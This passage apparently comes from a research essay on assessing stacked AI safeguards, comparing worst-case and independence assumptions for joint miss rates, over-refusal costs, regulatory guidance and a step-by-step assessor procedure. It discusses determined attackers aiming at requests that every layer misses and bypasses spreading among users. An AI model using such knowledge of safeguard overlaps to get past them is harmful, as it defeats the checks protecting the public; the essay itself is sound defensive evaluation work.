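The worst-case rule can also steer money towards the best single layer. In Yang's data, counting reviews as misses, the rules missed 78 dangerous actions and Haiku missed 76, so the worst case for the pair was 76 joint misses. Adding the pack of cloud rules cut the rules' misses to 62, and the worst case fell to 62 as well. A company judged by its worst-case figure would have paid for this 18% improvement, but the pair's actual joint misses, which numbered 14, could have fallen by at most two. All four judges already caught every cloud action that the new rules caught.

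This incentive conflicts with the usual reason for having several layers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US nuclear regulator's principle that nobody should rely exclusively on a single layer, however robust. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no known safety technique is reliable enough by itself, so very high safety usually requires several. Still, strengthening the best layer is sometimes the right choice, particularly against determined attackers, who may get past several weak layers almost as easily as one.

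A more serious problem is that the worst-case rule leads the company to refuse more honest users' requests. Suppose the company's limit for accidental requests is a joint miss rate of 0.5%. The stack already meets it, at 0.4%, but the worst-case estimate is 2%. To pass, the company lowers A's threshold until A misses only 0.5%. Each halving of A's misses doubles the number of harmless requests it refuses, so if A used to refuse one million of these a year, it now refuses four million.

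The company might think this worthwhile because it expects to prevent 13,500 harmful answers. If each wrongful refusal does 1/500 as much harm as a harmful answer, the extra three million refusals do as much harm as 6,000 harmful answers. But if the joint misses fall in the same proportion as A's, they actually fall from 3,600 to 900. The company would then prevent only 2,700 harmful answers and, because it overstated the risk, do more harm than good.

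Defenders of the worst-case rule can fairly reply that the threshold causes the refusals and that assuming independence has a similar side effect. That assumption gives a company a reason to add layers, and added layers can refuse many more harmless requests, as they did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests. But harmless requests still get refused, so a company needs a separate limit on wrongful refusals, measured on the assembled stack, whichever rule it uses for misses.

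### What official guidance and companies ask for

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Official guidance has mostly not specified that value.

In November 2026, Srivastava, an independent researcher, proposed a framework in which assessors use the Fréchet bounds "unless independence is demonstrated". If a company claims that two controls fail independently, the assessor treats them as possibly correlated until a test with both degraded shows otherwise. The framework also keeps misuse separate from accidental failure, because the chance that someone attempts misuse changes in response to the controls. Srivastava describes it as a specification that nobody has yet validated in practice, so there is no evidence that companies using it make better decisions.

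The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, does not specify a dependence assumption. It asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but accepts qualitative ratings such as "moderate". Developers must include a safety margin that allows for safeguards being circumvented or switched off, and test important safeguards under adversarial pressure. They could meet these requirements with a worst-case bound, a measured joint miss rate or something less precise. The code also encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical capabilities, which is a reason not to respond to every uncertainty by refusing more requests.

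NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US national standards agency, is closer to separate rules. It recommends profiling each kind of attacker, since a criminal group and a government might use the same capability differently. It also suggests repeating red-team tests after adding safeguards and leaving a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. Its recommended practices don't specify how to treat overlapping misses. They cover only deliberate misuse, so a company following them would still need its own method for accidental harm.

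The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume, then reassess their safeguards regularly. It accepts red-team results for the combined safeguards or for individual components. Of the two, only combined tests can reveal overlap, so a developer who relies on component tests should state a dependence assumption.

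*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth, the use of several protections in case some fail, among its core safety principles. This principle supports building several layers, but it doesn't commit a company to any figure for how often they fail together.

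### What other industries do about shared failures

Engineers who assess safety systems usually assume something between full independence and total overlap. Littlewood and colleagues describe two common compromises. One sets the lowest failure rate that anyone may claim for a redundant system. The other sets a minimum for the chance that the second channel fails when the first has failed, much like a beta factor. They call these limits "rules of thumb" that an industry accepts as cautious enough, possibly without a solid scientific basis. The problem is worse for software, because there is less experience to support a consensus.

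A beta factor chosen for hardware could therefore be much too low for AI safeguards. For Haiku and Opus in Yang's data, with reviews counted as catches, a beta factor of 0.1 predicts about 11 joint misses, but there were 29. A beta factor of about 0.46 would match that result. A company could set minimum beta factors for different combinations of layers, but it would need measurements of its own layers to justify them.

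Nuclear regulators treat sabotage separately from equipment failure. They define an attacker the plant must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat, instead of adding sabotage to the failure probabilities. The EU code similarly requires developers to protect AI models against theft by attackers that include a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. It sets no equivalent standard for people trying to get past a model's safeguards, though it does require testers to match the abilities of the relevant misusers. A company could define its determined attacker in the same way, by budget, skill and time, and test whether its safeguards together stop that attacker.

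### A procedure for an assessor

An assessor can combine the strengths of these rules by starting with the worst case for each population and relaxing it only where a measurement justifies the change.

1. **Describe the stack.** Record which layers can block a request alone and which work as a cascade. Decide whether a request for human review counts as a miss, and whether the estimate counts requests, people or goals.
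2. **Separate the populations.** Classify sources by behaviour and account history, not by wording alone. If the evidence can't distinguish two populations, use the higher estimate for both.
3. **Set the limits.** Before testing, choose an acceptable risk for each population and a maximum rate of wrongful refusals.
4. **Measure each layer.** Use everyday requests for accidental sources, several rewordings for casual misusers and adaptive attacks for determined attackers. Use upper confidence limits, not the observed rates.
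5. **Calculate the worst case for each population.** If every population is within its limit, no milder assumption is necessary.
6. **Measure joint misses where the result is too high.** Run all the layers on the same requests, starting with the population that exceeds its limit by the most. Replace the worst case with the upper limit of the measured rate.
7. **Add a margin for the difference between tests and real use.** Past comparisons of predictions with later audits are the best guide to its size. Without them, keep the worst case for any population whose harm would be severe.
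8. **Test harmless requests on the same stack.** If it refuses too many, change the layers and repeat the measurements.

Suppose the example service may let through at most 10,000 harmful answers a year from accidental and casual sources together, with a separate limit for determined attackers. The worst case for the two groups is 22,975, which exceeds the limit. Testing accidental requests lowers the total to 11,975, and testing casual ones as well lowers it to 9,300, which meets the limit without assuming independence for anyone. Srivastava notes that confidence limits weaken when combined. With two 95% confidence limits, the chance that both hold is at least 90%, so a company that wants 95% overall should use 97.5% for each.

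If there are too few joint tests, the assessor can use Littlewood and colleagues' Bayesian method to also take into account what the company knows about the separate layers. The assessor starts with a probability distribution for A's miss rate, B's miss rate and their joint miss rate, then updates it with the numbers of requests that both missed, only A missed, only B missed and neither missed. Even experts find the starting distribution hard to specify, and it can strongly affect the result when data are scarce. When several starting distributions seem reasonable, the assessor may have to use the most pessimistic one.

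An assessor should never use tests on ordinary requests to justify a milder assumption for determined attackers. Yang warns that a company can't treat near-independence in that study as protection against someone who aims for the requests that both layers miss. The assessor should instead use the results of adaptive attacks on the whole stack and check them against the best layer's rate under the strongest known attacks, though neither figure covers an attack that nobody has tried.

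### When a population loses its milder assumption

A milder dependence assumption for accidental sources and casual misusers should be dropped as soon as the evidence for it no longer applies. The replacement depends on what has changed.

If the users behave as before but the layers have changed, the assessor should return to the worst case, using new miss rates for the changed layers. Under Srivastava's default rules, when evidence depends critically on a component, a minor change to it requires a new test and a major change invalidates the evidence. For the most advanced models, the European Commission also asks for an updated report at least every six months if the model has changed.

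If a bypass has spread, or people or their AI agents have started searching for one, the users' behaviour has changed and the worst case at the old miss rates is not enough. The assessor should then use miss rates measured under attack for that population until the company blocks the bypass or stops the repeated attempts.

A regular test can catch gradual changes. In the example, the company accepts a joint miss rate of about 0.78% for accidental requests, including the margin. Each month it could run 1,000 new test requests, modelled on recent accidents, through the whole stack. It would withdraw the milder assumption if 14 or more got past every layer. At the accepted rate, chance alone would produce that result in fewer than 3% of months. If the layers' misses came to overlap completely, so that 2% of requests got through, the test would detect the change in about 93% of months.
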